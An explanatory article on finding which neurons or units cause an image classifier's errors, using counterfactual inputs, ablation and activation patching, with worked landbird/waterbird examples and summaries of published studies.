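# Locating the neurons responsible for a classifier's errors with counterfactual inputs and ablation

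## What it means for a neuron to be responsible for a wrong classification

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "waterbird" or "landbird". A deep classifier does this with a neural network, which is a stack of layers made up of many small computing elements called neurons. Each neuron turns the numbers it receives into one new number. When the network mislabels a picture, we can ask which neurons caused the mistake and test the answer by changing them, because anyone with a copy of the network can rerun and alter every step of its arithmetic.

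Researchers switch neurons off, increase their activations, or give them the values they would have had on a slightly different image, then score each neuron by how much the output changes. These scores can guide repairs, but they can also mislead, partly because calling a neuron "responsible" can mean at least three different things.

### From picture to decision

A picture enters the network as a grid of pixel values. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that picture. Each later layer does the same with the activations of the layer before it, until the last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax formula then converts the logits into probabilities without changing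 their order, so the network predicts the class with the highest logit.

Convolutional networks, a common design for images, slide a small set of weights (a filter) across the picture and record its output at every position in an output map. Papers differ on what counts as one neuron. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) uses the word for a single element of a filter's output map. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) counts the whole map as one unit. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) counts any single output dimension of any component. "Unit" is the safer word for whatever part an experimenter scores, whether a neuron, a filter or a row of a weight matrix. The choice matters because switching off a whole filter removes its signal from the entire picture, while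 switching off one element removes it from only one spot.

The margin measures how wrong the classifier is on a picture. It is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class. The margin is negative when the classifier is wrong, and changing a unit corrects the error if it raises the margin above zero.

### A landbird over water

Suppose a classifier with two classes labels a photograph of a landbird over a lake "waterbird". Four units in its last layer feed the two logits:

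| Unit | Responds to | Activation | Weight to "waterbird" | Weight to "landbird" | Contribution to margin | Margin with this unit at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | water texture | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 | −3.0 | +1.5 |
| u2 | long bill | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| u3 | perching shape | 1.0 | 0 | 2 | +2.0 | −3.5 |
| u4 | any bird | 4.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1.5 |

The "waterbird" logit is 2.0 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1 + 4.0 × 1 = 7.5. The "landbird" logit is 1.0 × 2 + 4.0 × 1 = 6.0, so the margin is −1.5. Setting u1 to zero lowers the "waterbird" logit to 4.5 and raises the margin to +1.5, so the classifier labels the bird correctly. Zeroing any other single unit leaves the label wrong.

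The unit u4 has the highest activation of the four and contributes 4.0 of the 7.5 points for the wrong class, "waterbird". It contributes the same amount to the correct class, so it does not affect which class wins. Someone who scored units only by their contribution to the "waterbird" logit would blame u4 most.

The sums are this easy because the four units feed directly into the logits. A unit in an earlier layer affects the margin through later nonlinear layers, so measuring its effect exactly generally requires changing it and rerunning the network.

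Setting u1 to zero is an ablation, which replaces a unit's activation or weights with a value meant to carry no information about the input. Values other than zero can be used, and the choice can change the result. Excitation raises a unit's activation above its natural value to see what the unit pushes the output towards. A counterfactual input is a copy of the picture that differs in one respect, here the same bird in the same pose with a forest instead of the lake. An activation swap, better known as activation patching, gives one unit the activation it has on the counterfactual input while the rest of the network processes the original.

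The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) illustrates the swap with a sound classifier, where an activation from one recording's run is copied into another's to see whether the "vacuum cleaner" logit rises enough to change the prediction. A swap is more selective than an ablation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that an activation can carry many pieces of information at once. Ablation disturbs all of them, while a swap between two closely matched inputs disturbs only what differs between the two. For example, zeroing u4 erases the information that the picture contains a bird, which swapping in u4's activation from the forest picture should preserve.

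### Active, necessary, sufficient

Someone who blames u1 for the error may mean only that u1 is active when the classifier makes errors of this kind. This is a correlation, and recording activations is enough to establish it. A stronger claim is that u1 is necessary for the error, so that removing its signal corrects the label. An ablation or a swap can test this. A different claim is that u1's signal is sufficient to cause the error, so that adding it to a picture the classifier gets right makes the label wrong. Excitation tests this, and so does a swap in the opposite direction, from the lake picture into the forest one.

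All three can hold for u1 at once, but if the example changes slightly, one can hold for a unit without the others. For instance, a fifth unit that responds to ripples and has zero weight to both classes would be active in every error over water, but changing its activation would never change a label.

The converse fails too. Suppose half of all photographs show waterbirds, 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds have water behind them, and the classifier goes wrong exactly where bird and background disagree. Then 5% of the pictures with water are errors and so are 5% of the pictures without, which makes u1's activation useless for predicting whether the classifier is wrong. Removing u1 can still correct the landbirds over water. (Looking only at landbirds would bring the correlation back, but one has to know to look there.)

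In a picture of a different landbird, this time in a forest, u1 is zero and the other three units have the values in the table, so the margin is +1.5. Raising the long-bill unit u2 from 0.5 to 2.5 increases the "waterbird" logit from 4.5 to 6.5, above the "landbird" logit of 6.0. u2's signal is therefore sufficient for the error in this picture. It was not necessary for the error in the lake picture, where zeroing u2 only moved the margin from −1.5 to −1.0. If all the landbirds in the data have short bills, u2 will never be high during a natural error.

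A neuron can be necessary for an error without being sufficient to cause it. In a third example, the bird is again over water, but it has a stronger perching shape (u3 at 2.0) and a longish bill (u2 at 1.5), with u1 and u4 as before. The logits are 8.5 for "waterbird" and 8.0 for "landbird", and zeroing either u1 or u2 corrects the error. With both at zero, the margin is +4.0, and restoring u1 alone lowers it only to +1.0. Restoring u2 alone doesn't bring back the error either, so the error needs both signals.

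Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with logic gates. If an outcome needs both A and B, removing either one prevents it, but supplying only one doesn't produce it. If either is enough, supplying one produces the outcome, and preventing it requires removing both. Their examples come from language models, where the behaviour of interest is usually the correct answer, so they apply "necessary" and "sufficient" to the correct answer instead of the error. In their terms, a swap that corrects a mistake shows that the new activation is sufficient to restore the right answer, which also shows that the old activation was necessary for the wrong one.

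Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, derives an exact expression for the difference between swapping and ablating a component in an idealised network whose output is the sum of its components. Replacing a component's activation with its activation on the counterfactual input changes the output in proportion to the difference between the two activations, whereas ablating the component changes the output in proportion to its activation on the original input. Neither effect bounds the other, and Khemais constructs pairs of inputs for which swapping any one component flips the decision but no single ablation does.

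In real networks too, the neurons that respond to a problem can differ from the neurons that cause it. Singh and Krishna (2026), in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, studied a model that reconstructs hidden parts of radar images, and asked which neurons account for the harm done by speckle, the grainy noise typical of radar. They found 36 neurons that responded selectively to speckle under the test conditions, but restoring these neurons to their clean-image activations made reconstruction slightly worse. Restoring a different set of 64 neurons, chosen by their estimated effect on the output, recovered 44.1% of the lost accuracy, measured as correlation with the true scene. They kept 96.5% of that gain when they held the speckle-selective neurons at their noisy values. The model is not a classifier, and when they moved on to classifying land cover, only restoring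 the entire layer gave a clear gain.

Claims that a neuron is necessary or sufficient for an error are also limited to the conditions tested. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that ablation suggests necessity "on a distribution" of inputs, that adding a signal suggests sufficiency "in a context", and that either one can push activations outside their usual range. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, add that a claim of necessity about a specific input has to specify what stays fixed when the component is removed. This is easy for a classifier, because one can rerun the same picture with one unit off and let everything else compute as usual, but the result applies only to that picture.

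Published work does not always stay within these limits. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supports. This was a pilot study, and its judgments depended on how one reads verbs like "encodes" and "mediates", so it measures loose wording more than false results.

### From brain lesions to switched-off filters

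The logic comes from neuroscience. In the 1820s, Jean Pierre Flourens was removing parts of animals' brains to see which abilities the animals lost, and later in the century Paul Broca and others drew similar inferences from patients with brain damage. *Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018) describes the procedure that grew out of this work. Researchers first show that activity in a region changes along with a behaviour, then interfere with the region to confirm that it is a cause. The inference is strongest with a double dissociation, where damage to one area impairs function A and spares B, and damage to another area does the opposite.

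Brain experiments also suggest that a neuron can contribute to a decision without being necessary for it. Neurons in one part of a monkey's parietal cortex track the evidence as the animal decides, and earlier experimenters had biased choices slightly by stimulating them. In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) silenced this area in one hemisphere of four monkeys. This biased the monkeys' decisions at first, but the bias faded over a few hundred trials while the neurons stayed silent. The researchers concluded that "causation does not imply necessity". A trained classifier does not relearn between pictures as a monkey does between trials, but other units can still compensate for a missing one.

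Morcos and colleagues brought the lesion method to bear on a habit of deep-learning research, that of explaining a network by its most selective units. They borrowed an index from neuroscience. For each unit, take its average activation on the class that excites it most, μ_max, and its average over all other classes, μ_−max, and compute

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_−max) / (μ_max + μ_−max).

A unit's selectivity is 0 if it responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. Units were set to zero one at a time to measure how much the network's test loss rose. In a small network for handwritten digits, selectivity barely predicted the rise in loss (a rank correlation of 0.095, on a scale from −1 to 1). In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective filters tended to raise the loss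 less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship.

Analysing neurons from different layers together may explain part of the puzzle. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) also found that selectivity was a poor guide to a neuron's importance across a whole network. Within a single layer, however, more selective neurons did matter more, at least in networks with ReLU activations. Their networks were not convolutional and they removed neurons cumulatively instead of one at a time, so this does not overturn the layer-by-layer result of Morcos and colleagues.

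A more important objection was that overall accuracy can hide large losses on individual classes. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment on networks for recognising objects and places, and recorded accuracy for each class separately. In a network with 365 place classes, removing one filter that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on "youth hostel" by 23 percentage points and on "bedroom" by 15. A 23-point loss on one class out of 365 lowers the overall figure by about 0.06 points. For more than half of the filters in the last convolutional layer, removing the filter lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, and a filter's selectivity did predict the size of its worst single-class loss.

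The worst of 365 class losses will look large partly by chance, so it has to be compared with a baseline. When Zhou and colleagues removed random mixtures of filters instead of individual ones, the worst-class losses were smaller. The two studies are compatible because selective filters affect the average little but affect a few classes a good deal, and those classes are the relevant ones for someone tracing a particular kind of error.

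In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) later trained networks with a penalty on selectivity. Test accuracy rose by more than 2% in one network and did not fall in another when its average selectivity was reduced by a factor of 2.5. So a network does not have to learn highly selective units to perform well. These results don't establish whether a selective unit in an already trained network causes its errors, because a network that has learned to depend on a water-texture filter still depends on it even if it could have been trained not to.

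Researchers can test a group of units for both necessity and sufficiency on the same class. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, ranked the 512 filters in one layer of a scene classifier by how much removing each one hurt the recognition of ski resorts. The intact network scored 81.4% at telling ski resorts from everything else, where guessing scores 50%. Removing the top 20 filters lowered the score to 53.5%, so as a group they were close to necessary. The network still scored 77.7% with only those 20 left in the layer, so they were also nearly sufficient, given the rest of the network.

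These experiments mostly test which units a classifier needs to be right. Removing a unit can also correct some of a classifier's errors. Zhou and colleagues noticed slight gains in a few classes after an ablation but saw no meaningful pattern in them. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports a clearer case, in which switching off 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz improved a music classifier's accuracy on country and pop. The paper suggests that over-reliance on those neurons had caused some of the earlier misclassifications.

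## Stating the error and building a counterfactual input

A search for responsible units starts with choosing which error to explain. It could be one misclassified picture, a pair of classes the classifier confuses, or a group of pictures on which it does badly. This choice affects what to measure at the output and what to change in the picture.

A single picture counted as a mistake may not be a real error by the classifier, in which case there is no faulty neuron to find. In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) examined the mistakes of EVA02-L, a classifier with 90.05% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They judged that most came from wrong labels or from pictures showing several objects.

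They also examined two classes that CLIP confuses. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, can classify a picture by comparing it with the names of the classes. Used this way, it labelled only seven of the 50 ImageNet validation pictures of viaducts (14%) "steel arch bridge", but a search of a much larger image collection found many more stone bridges with the same wrong label.

More than one cue can cause a classifier to fail on a subgroup. In UrbanCars, a set of artificially assembled scenes, the classifier must tell urban cars from country cars. *Visual Data Diagnosis and Debiasing with Concept Graphs* (2024) reports that 95% of urban cars in the training pictures have an urban background and 95% have an urban object beside them, and that country cars follow the same pattern with country scenes and objects. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports that after ordinary training, ResNet-50,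 a widely used convolutional network, was 98.5% accurate on pictures mixed like the training set. Accuracy was 8.3 points lower when only the background pointed to the wrong class, 10.1 points lower when only the object did, and 61.4 points lower when both did.

These figures show why an investigator who wants to explain errors should start from the errors. Adding one misleading cue to ordinary pictures lowers accuracy by about 10 points, which makes each cue look minor. But in pictures where both cues mislead, correcting either one should raise accuracy by more than 50 points.

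### Choosing what to measure

For the landbird over the lake, the table gives five possible measures of the output after different changes to the four units.

| Change | "Waterbird" logit | "Landbird" logit | Margin | Probability of "landbird" | Rank of "landbird" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 6.0 | −1.5 | 18% | 2nd |
| Zero u4 (any bird) | 3.5 | 2.0 | −1.5 | 18% | 2nd |
| Zero u2 (long bill) | 7.0 | 6.0 | −1.0 | 27% | 2nd |
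| Halve all four units | 3.75 | 3.0 | −0.75 | 32% | 2nd |
| Zero u1 (water) | 4.5 | 6.0 | +1.5 | 82% | 1st |

If we measured only the wrong class's logit, we would again attribute most of the error to u4, even though zeroing it leaves the margin at −1.5. Heimersheim and Nanda point out more generally that logits have an arbitrary baseline, because adding 1 to all of them does not change the output.

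The margin solves this problem but introduces another. Halving all four units raises the margin by 0.75, more than zeroing u2 does, even though halving every unit does not target the misleading evidence. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this for differences between logits. Indiscriminate damage pushes a network towards equal scores, which looks like an improvement when the wrong answer had the highest score. Recording the two logits as well as the margin reveals this damage. Zeroing u1 leaves the "landbird" logit at 6.0, whereas halving all the units cuts it to 3.0.

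With two classes, the probability of the correct one is 1/(1 + e^(−margin)), so it contains the same information as the margin, but on a nonlinear scale. Raising the margin by 2 adds 44 percentage points to the probability if the margin starts at −1.5, but less than 2 points if it starts at +4. A unit that contributes equally to the margin in two pictures can therefore look important in one and negligible in the other when its effect is measured by probability.

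Accuracy and rank are coarser still. Zeroing u2 makes up a third of the shortfall but changes neither measure, because "landbird" is still in second place. If several units each contribute part of an error, these measures assign the whole effect to whichever one happens to tip the decision. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore prefer continuous measures for finding candidate units and accept accuracy for confirming a result. For a failing subgroup, accuracy is also what one wants to improve.

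With more than two classes, the highest-scoring wrong class can change during an experiment. If an ablation lowers "steel arch bridge" below "viaduct" but leaves "dam" above both, the difference between the two bridge logits changes sign, but the picture is still misclassified. When a classifier confuses two classes, it makes sense to score units by the difference between those two logits and then check the full margin.

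### Recompositing and removal

A counterfactual input is easiest to make when the original picture was put together from parts. The best-known example is Waterbirds, the source of the landbird-over-water problem. *Just Train Twice* (2021) explains how the dataset's makers cut birds out of one photograph collection and pasted them onto scenes from another. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In training, 95% of each class has the matching background, while the test set splits each class evenly between the two.

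The test set does not consist of matched pairs, so comparing landbirds over water with other landbirds in forests mixes the effect of the background with differences between the birds. Making a pair requires pasting the same cut-out bird onto a second background. This is possible because the bird photographs come with pixel-accurate outlines, as *ExMap* (2024) notes. Most photographs have no such outlines. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) instead uses a detector that separates bird from background, trained on only 287 coarse hand-drawn masks.

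UrbanCars allows finer control because its scenes have three layers: background, car and accompanying object. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) builds pairs that differ only in the background, keeping the car's outline, pose and scale and the object's identity and position the same. It also builds counterfactuals for the other cue, the object, by removing it and restoring the background that was there before the object was added. A third kind of counterfactual changes both cues, which suits images where both mislead.

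Removing an object from an ordinary photograph is always an approximation, because the photograph doesn't show what was behind the object and something else has to be painted in. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *What is Missing?* that this new content may introduce concepts of its own.

Image-editing models can now make these changes from a written instruction, with mixed results. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (*LINE*, 2026) developed a method for describing in words what a neuron responds to. To test some of the descriptions, they took photographs that strongly activated a neuron in a ResNet-50 scene classifier, asked Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 to "Remove the {concept} from the image", and measured the activation again. Removing the volcano brought a volcano neuron's activation close to zero, and removing the steam train did the same for a steam-train neuron.

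Other edits failed. For two neurons, the model sometimes left part of the concept in the picture. For another, it altered unrelated features, and the activation rose in one picture out of six. The edited pictures also sometimes differed in resolution from the originals, which could lower activations artificially. The researchers noticed this problem when they increased the number of pictures. They concluded that someone still has to inspect the edits by eye. An activation may fail to fall because the description is wrong or the edit is bad, and it may fall only because the resolution changed. The test also measures only the neuron's activation, not whether the classifier's label depends on it.

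### Letting a search choose the edit

Replacing an image's background makes sense as a test only if you already suspect that the background is causing the error. If you don't suspect any particular feature, you can search for a change to the input that corrects the label, then examine what changed.

Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability*, search for the change inside the network. The last convolutional layer produces a grid of features, each cell covering roughly one region of the picture. They dampen the features around each cell in turn and record how far the prediction drops. They then swap the cell with the largest drop for a similar one from 20 correctly classified pictures, choosing a replacement that also favours the correct class. They repeat this until the label is right, and count the attempt as a failure after 100 replacements.

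In one example, the classifier had labelled a cactus wren "Geococcyx", the genus of roadrunners. The comparison before and after the replacements identified the head as support for the wrong label and the feet as support for the right one. To test such maps, the researchers blurred pictures, restored the pixels in the order the map ranked them, and measured how quickly the class score recovered. On bird photographs with ResNet-50, their method scored 43.02 and the next best 41.31. With VGG-16, an existing method scored higher, with 39.26 against 34.25. This test measures how well a map ranks regions by their effect on the score, but it doesn't show that the wren's head caused the error. The combined features also come from several birds, so there may be no real picture that would produce them.

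Augustin and colleagues search for an actual picture using Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, guided by text. If the sampler adds no further randomness, the starting noise and the text guidance completely determine the finished image. One can then calculate how to adjust both to raise any quantity computed from the image, including a classifier's confidence or one neuron's activation.

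For each misclassified viaduct, the researchers first found settings that reproduced the original photograph. They then adjusted those settings to raise the probability of "viaduct", with a penalty for changing anything outside the bridge. The edits changed the shape of the arch, and the researchers concluded that CLIP separates the two classes by the shape of the arch rather than the material. For one photograph, the edit raised confidence in "viaduct" from 0.00 to 0.99.

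To investigate a neuron, they reversed the penalty, protecting the object and leaving the background free to change. In simplified form, the search maximises

a(x′) − w · ‖S ⊙ (x′ − x)‖²,

where x is the original picture, x′ the edited one, a(x′) the neuron's activation, S a mask equal to 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and w the weight of the penalty. (The full version adds a similar penalty on the diffusion model's compressed copy of the picture.) Changing the sign of the first term produces an image that lowers the activation.

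One of the neurons came from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Earlier researchers had labelled it spurious for the class "fiddler crab", meaning that it responds to something other than the crab. Raising its activation produced more sand around the crab, and lowering it removed the sand. This changed the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" a lot, though the crab hardly changed. A neuron linked to "prairie chicken" added and removed dry grass in the same way. An older technique reached higher activations, but its images were mostly artificial patterns and usually lowered confidence in the class.

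For eight neurons, Augustin and colleagues made a heatmap of the areas that drove the neuron in the edited pictures and calculated the share lying outside the object. This share was between 0.77 and 0.86 for four neurons labeled "spurious", and between 0.31 and 0.50 for four "core" neurons, which should respond to the object itself. The researchers acknowledge that this check is biased. The search can change only the background, so it tends to create backgrounds that activate the neuron, which raises the share even for core neurons. The gap between the two groups is still evidence because both went through the same search, but it comes from very few neurons.

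The crab pictures are good evidence that the neuron responds to sand and that sand affects the label, but they don't show that sand affects the label through this neuron. The rest of the network also receives the sandier picture, and any other unit could be responsible for the change in confidence. To isolate this neuron's effect, one has to change its activation while holding the picture fixed, for instance by replacing it with the activation from the other picture in the pair.

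Generated edits can also go wrong. In one study, 30 participants rated edits that changed an image from one class to a similar one. They judged the new image realistic in 76.0% of ratings and agreed that mainly the object had changed in 89.1%. The study used only images from successful searches. In one failed search, the target was a Clumber, a breed of spaniel, but the diffusion model did not connect the word with a dog and drew a person.

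### When the cause is something missing

If a classifier makes an error because a concept is absent from a picture, removing things from the picture cannot reveal the cause. Hesse and colleagues studied neurons that encode such absences. They define a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept in a given picture if adding the concept lowers the neuron's activation.

Such a neuron needs a negative weight from a unit that detects the concept, and a positive contribution that keeps it active when the concept is absent. That contribution could come from another concept, an average over the previous layer, or the constant that the neuron adds to its weighted sum. When the concept appears, the negative input cancels the positive contribution.

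Suppose the bird classifier has an extra unit, v, with activation max(0, 2 − foliage), where "foliage" is the output of a leaf detector that reads 0 over the lake and 2 in the forest. Let v feed the "waterbird" logit with weight 1. The landbird's margin now depends on both water and foliage:

| | No foliage | Foliage |
|---|---|---|
| Water | −3.5 | −1.5 |
| No water | −0.5 | +1.5 |

Painting the lake a neutral grey raises the margin to −0.5, so the classifier still labels the bird a "waterbird". Because the picture has no leaves, v is still active, and switching it off requires adding leaves. An investigator who doesn't realize this might blame something else in the picture and keep deleting. A complete forest background corrects the label, but it removes the water and adds leaves at once, so it can't show how much each change contributed. Measuring each contribution requires all four pictures,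 with and without water and with and without leaves.

Hesse and colleagues demonstrated the same ambiguity in a small trained network that detects whether an image contains a green pixel. The output for "no green pixel" averaged 0.22 on images without one and −0.11 after they inserted one. A standard attribution method, which scores the pixels already in the image, highlighted only the red and blue pixels that supplied the positive input. A counterfactual method that swaps regions between images found the green pixel but could not show whether the network relied on its presence or its absence.

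Searching for images that maximise a neuron's activation fails for a related reason, because the images that activate it most are those without the concept. The researchers instead search for what minimises the activation. They also compute attributions for a class on images from other classes, where the missing concept is likely to appear.

They applied the first idea to ImageNet classifiers. For each channel in the last layer before the classification stage, they took the 100 pictures that activated it most and pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner. In the convolutional network VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with a patch from among those that activated the channel least. In ResNet-50, the figures were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03. The difference between random and least-activating patches was statistically significant for all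 512 channels in VGG19, 2,036 of the 2,048 in ResNet-50, and 615 of 768 neurons in a vision transformer.

Those counts are not very surprising, because the definition requires only that some pattern lower the activation in some context, and almost any unit with negative weights will satisfy it. The features that suppress each channel are more informative. In the examples the researchers inspected, features of one class often suppressed a channel important for a similar class. For instance, the activation of a channel supporting "Border Collie" fell when parts of a Leonberger, another dog breed, appeared.

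The effect on predictions is harder to measure. For every picture that ResNet-50 classified correctly, the researchers found the most important channel and pasted eight of the patches that activate it least around the border. This changed the label 84% of the time, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch can also add evidence for another class, as a Leonberger's face does for "Leonberger". When the researchers allowed the patches only to suppress neurons, the label changed 8.2% of the time, compared with 3.5% for random patches. Suppression alone accounts for a difference of under 5 percentage points. Its true effect could be larger, since they chose the patches for just one channel.

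A deliberately introduced fault gives a clearer case. In real collections of skin-lesion photographs, coloured patches often appear next to benign lesions. Hesse and colleagues exaggerated this pattern by adding an artificial patch to every benign training picture but no malignant ones. They trained one network as usual, penalised a second for using the patch as evidence for "benign", and penalised a third both for that and for using the patch as evidence against "malignant". The table gives each network's accuracy on different validation pictures.

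| Training | Benign, no patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, patch added |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Penalty for "benign" only | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| Penalty for both classes | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.43 |

The first network misclassified almost every benign lesion without a patch. Those pictures contained nothing to delete, but adding a patch raised accuracy on them from 0.04 to 1.00. The second network's repair dealt only with what was visible. It did fairly well on pictures without patches, but adding a patch to a malignant lesion still usually produced the wrong label.

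Much of the third network's dependence on patches remained, since adding a patch still cut its accuracy on malignant lesions from 0.88 to 0.43. The researchers consider this network largely free of the bias because its average accuracy on patch-free pictures, 0.81, equals that of a network trained on unbiased data, but accuracy on patch-free pictures doesn't measure how the network responds to a patch.

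### Checking the pair

Before using a pair of pictures to score units, one should confirm that both have the same correct label. Placing a landbird in a forest doesn't change its label. An edit that turns a wren into a roadrunner ought to change the prediction, and the units that cause the change may be working correctly.

Some studies change the correct answer on purpose. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which traces how models answer questions about pictures, mirrors photographs so that the correct answer switches between "left" and "right". It keeps only pairs where the model answers both versions correctly. Those pairs work for finding where a model represents direction, but a study of errors needs pairs where the model gets the original wrong and does better on the counterfactual.

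The counterfactual input should also differ from the original only in the intended cue. Layered scenes guarantee this because one layer can be changed while the others stay fixed. With a generated edit, one can measure how much changed outside the intended area and then inspect the images, since even a small numerical difference may include a meaningful change, such as a different beak shape.

The counterfactual input must also change the output by some minimum amount, set before anyone scores the units. In the original four-unit example, moving the landbird to the forest raised its margin by 3.0. If the margin had risen by only 0.1, there would be almost nothing to attribute, and any score divided by the total effect would be unstable. Requiring the label to change is stricter and can discard most of the data. In the UrbanCars results from *Peel, Don't Whack*, exact background swaps changed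 22.9% of the predictions and object swaps changed 18.0%. Investigators who keep only those pairs will learn about images where swapping one cue changes the label, and should report how many pairs they excluded.

Finally, the editing process itself may have changed the output. The ImageNet experiment controlled for this with random patches, which lowered VGG19's average activation by 0.30, compared with 2.04 for the least-activating patches, so pasting artefacts explain only a small part of the drop. For a repainted photograph, the equivalent control is to have the same image-editing model remove something irrelevant and save the result at the same resolution. For the landbird, the control is to paste the bird onto a different lake. If the second lake raises the margin by nearly as much as the forest does, the pair is poor evidence that water caused the error.

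## Switching units off and swapping in counterfactual activations

With a matched pair of pictures, an investigator can test how each unit inside the network affects the error. For the landbird over the lake and the same bird in a forest, an activation swap has six steps:

1. Run the classifier on the lake picture and save the margin and every unit's activation.
2. Run it on the forest picture and save the activations again.
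3. Choose a layer, and a unit or group of units in it.
4. In the lake run, overwrite the chosen unit's activation with the one from the forest run.
5. Compute the remaining layers as usual.
6. Record how far the margin moved.

The investigator returns to the unaltered lake run before testing the next unit, so that effects don't accumulate. An ablation follows the same steps but sets the unit to a value such as zero, so it may not need a second picture.

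Heimersheim and Nanda point out that an activation copied from the forest run depends on everything that came before it in that run. If u1, the water-texture unit, only passes on what earlier colour and texture filters detected, swapping u1 corrects the label even though the water signal began in an earlier layer. Finding where the signal began requires testing those layers too. They suggest starting with whole layers and moving to smaller parts. The last stage is "path patching", where only one later unit receives the swapped activation and the others still receive the original.

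### Ablating activations and ablating weights

Setting an activation to zero affects only one run of the network on one picture, whereas setting a weight to zero changes the network itself and so affects its runs on every picture.

Zeroing a unit's weights can have the same effect as zeroing its activation. The only non-zero outgoing weight of u1 is 1.5, to "waterbird", and zeroing it moves the lake picture's margin to +1.5, just as zeroing the activation does. Zeroing u1's incoming weights may give a different result, because the constant in its sum remains. If that constant were 0.3, u1 would output 0.3 on every picture and the lake picture's margin would be +1.05.

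Some weight ablations also involve retraining. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026), which uses "neuron" for a single weight, sets the largest weights of an image classifier to zero and retrains the others. The procedure resets the zeroed weights after each update, because the training algorithm carries over momentum from earlier steps and blocking their updates does not keep them at zero. The accuracy after retraining measures whether the network can learn to work without those weights, whereas explaining an error the current network makes requires keeping the other weights fixed.

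### Five replacement values

On the lake picture, the other three units together add 1.5 to the margin, and u1 subtracts 1.5 times its activation. If we set u1's activation to a, the margin is 1.5 − 1.5a, so the label is correct when a is below 1. Suppose half of all pictures show water, and u1 averages 2.2 on those and 0.2 on the rest, so its overall average is 1.2.

| Replacement for u1 | Value | Margin | Label |
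|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | −1.5 | Waterbird |
| Zero | 0 | +1.5 | Landbird |
| Average over all pictures | 1.2 | −0.3 | Waterbird |
| Random other picture, if it shows water | 2.2 | −1.8 | Waterbird |
| Random other picture, if it shows land | 0.2 | +1.2 | Landbird |
| Same bird over land | 0.2 | +1.2 | Landbird |

So whether "removing" u1 corrects the error depends on the value that replaces it. The results are compatible because each value tests something different.

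Setting u1 to zero shows what the classifier does when u1 sends nothing forward, but zero need not be a neutral value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, calls zero "an arbitrary value to the model". Here u1 has an activation of 0.2 even on the forest picture, so zeroing it removes slightly more than the lake added.

Setting u1 to its average shows what happens when u1 no longer distinguishes this picture from any other. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits an activation into its average over a reference set and the current input's deviation from that average. Setting the activation to zero removes both parts, while setting it to the average removes only the deviation. At its average, u1 still contributes 1.8 points to "waterbird", which is enough to keep the label wrong.

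The choice of reference set matters a lot when we are explaining an error. If we averaged u1 only over the landbirds that the classifier gets wrong, nearly all of which appear over water, the replacement would be about 2.2 and the margin would fall to −1.8. The ablation would then keep the signal that these errors share.

Replacing u1's activation with its value on a random other picture shows what happens when u1 carries information from an unrelated scene. The result depends on the picture drawn, so the investigator repeats the test and averages the margins. The average here is −0.3, the same margin as with u1 set to its average activation, because u1 affects the margin linearly. But half of the draws correct the label, which the average activation does not do. When nonlinear layers follow the unit, the average margin over the draws can also differ from the margin at the average activation.

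Swapping in u1's counterfactual value measures how much of the background's effect passes through u1. Moving the bird to the forest raised the margin by 3.0, and swapping u1 alone raises it by 2.7. The other 0.3 must come through other units, perhaps because the perching shape stands out slightly better among trees. A swap changes only activations that differ between the pictures, so it cannot detect the long-bill unit u2, which lowers the margin by 0.5 in both.

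### The constant that minimises loss

The fifth option is to search for the value that disturbs the network least. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define it as follows. Let f(x) be the network's output on input x, and f(x, a) its output when the chosen unit has activation a. The optimal constant is

a* = the value of a that minimises E[ L( f(x, a), f(x) ) ],

where E is the average over inputs and L is a loss that measures how far the altered output is from the original one. No formula gives a* in general, so Li and Janson start from the unit's average activation and improve it by gradient descent.

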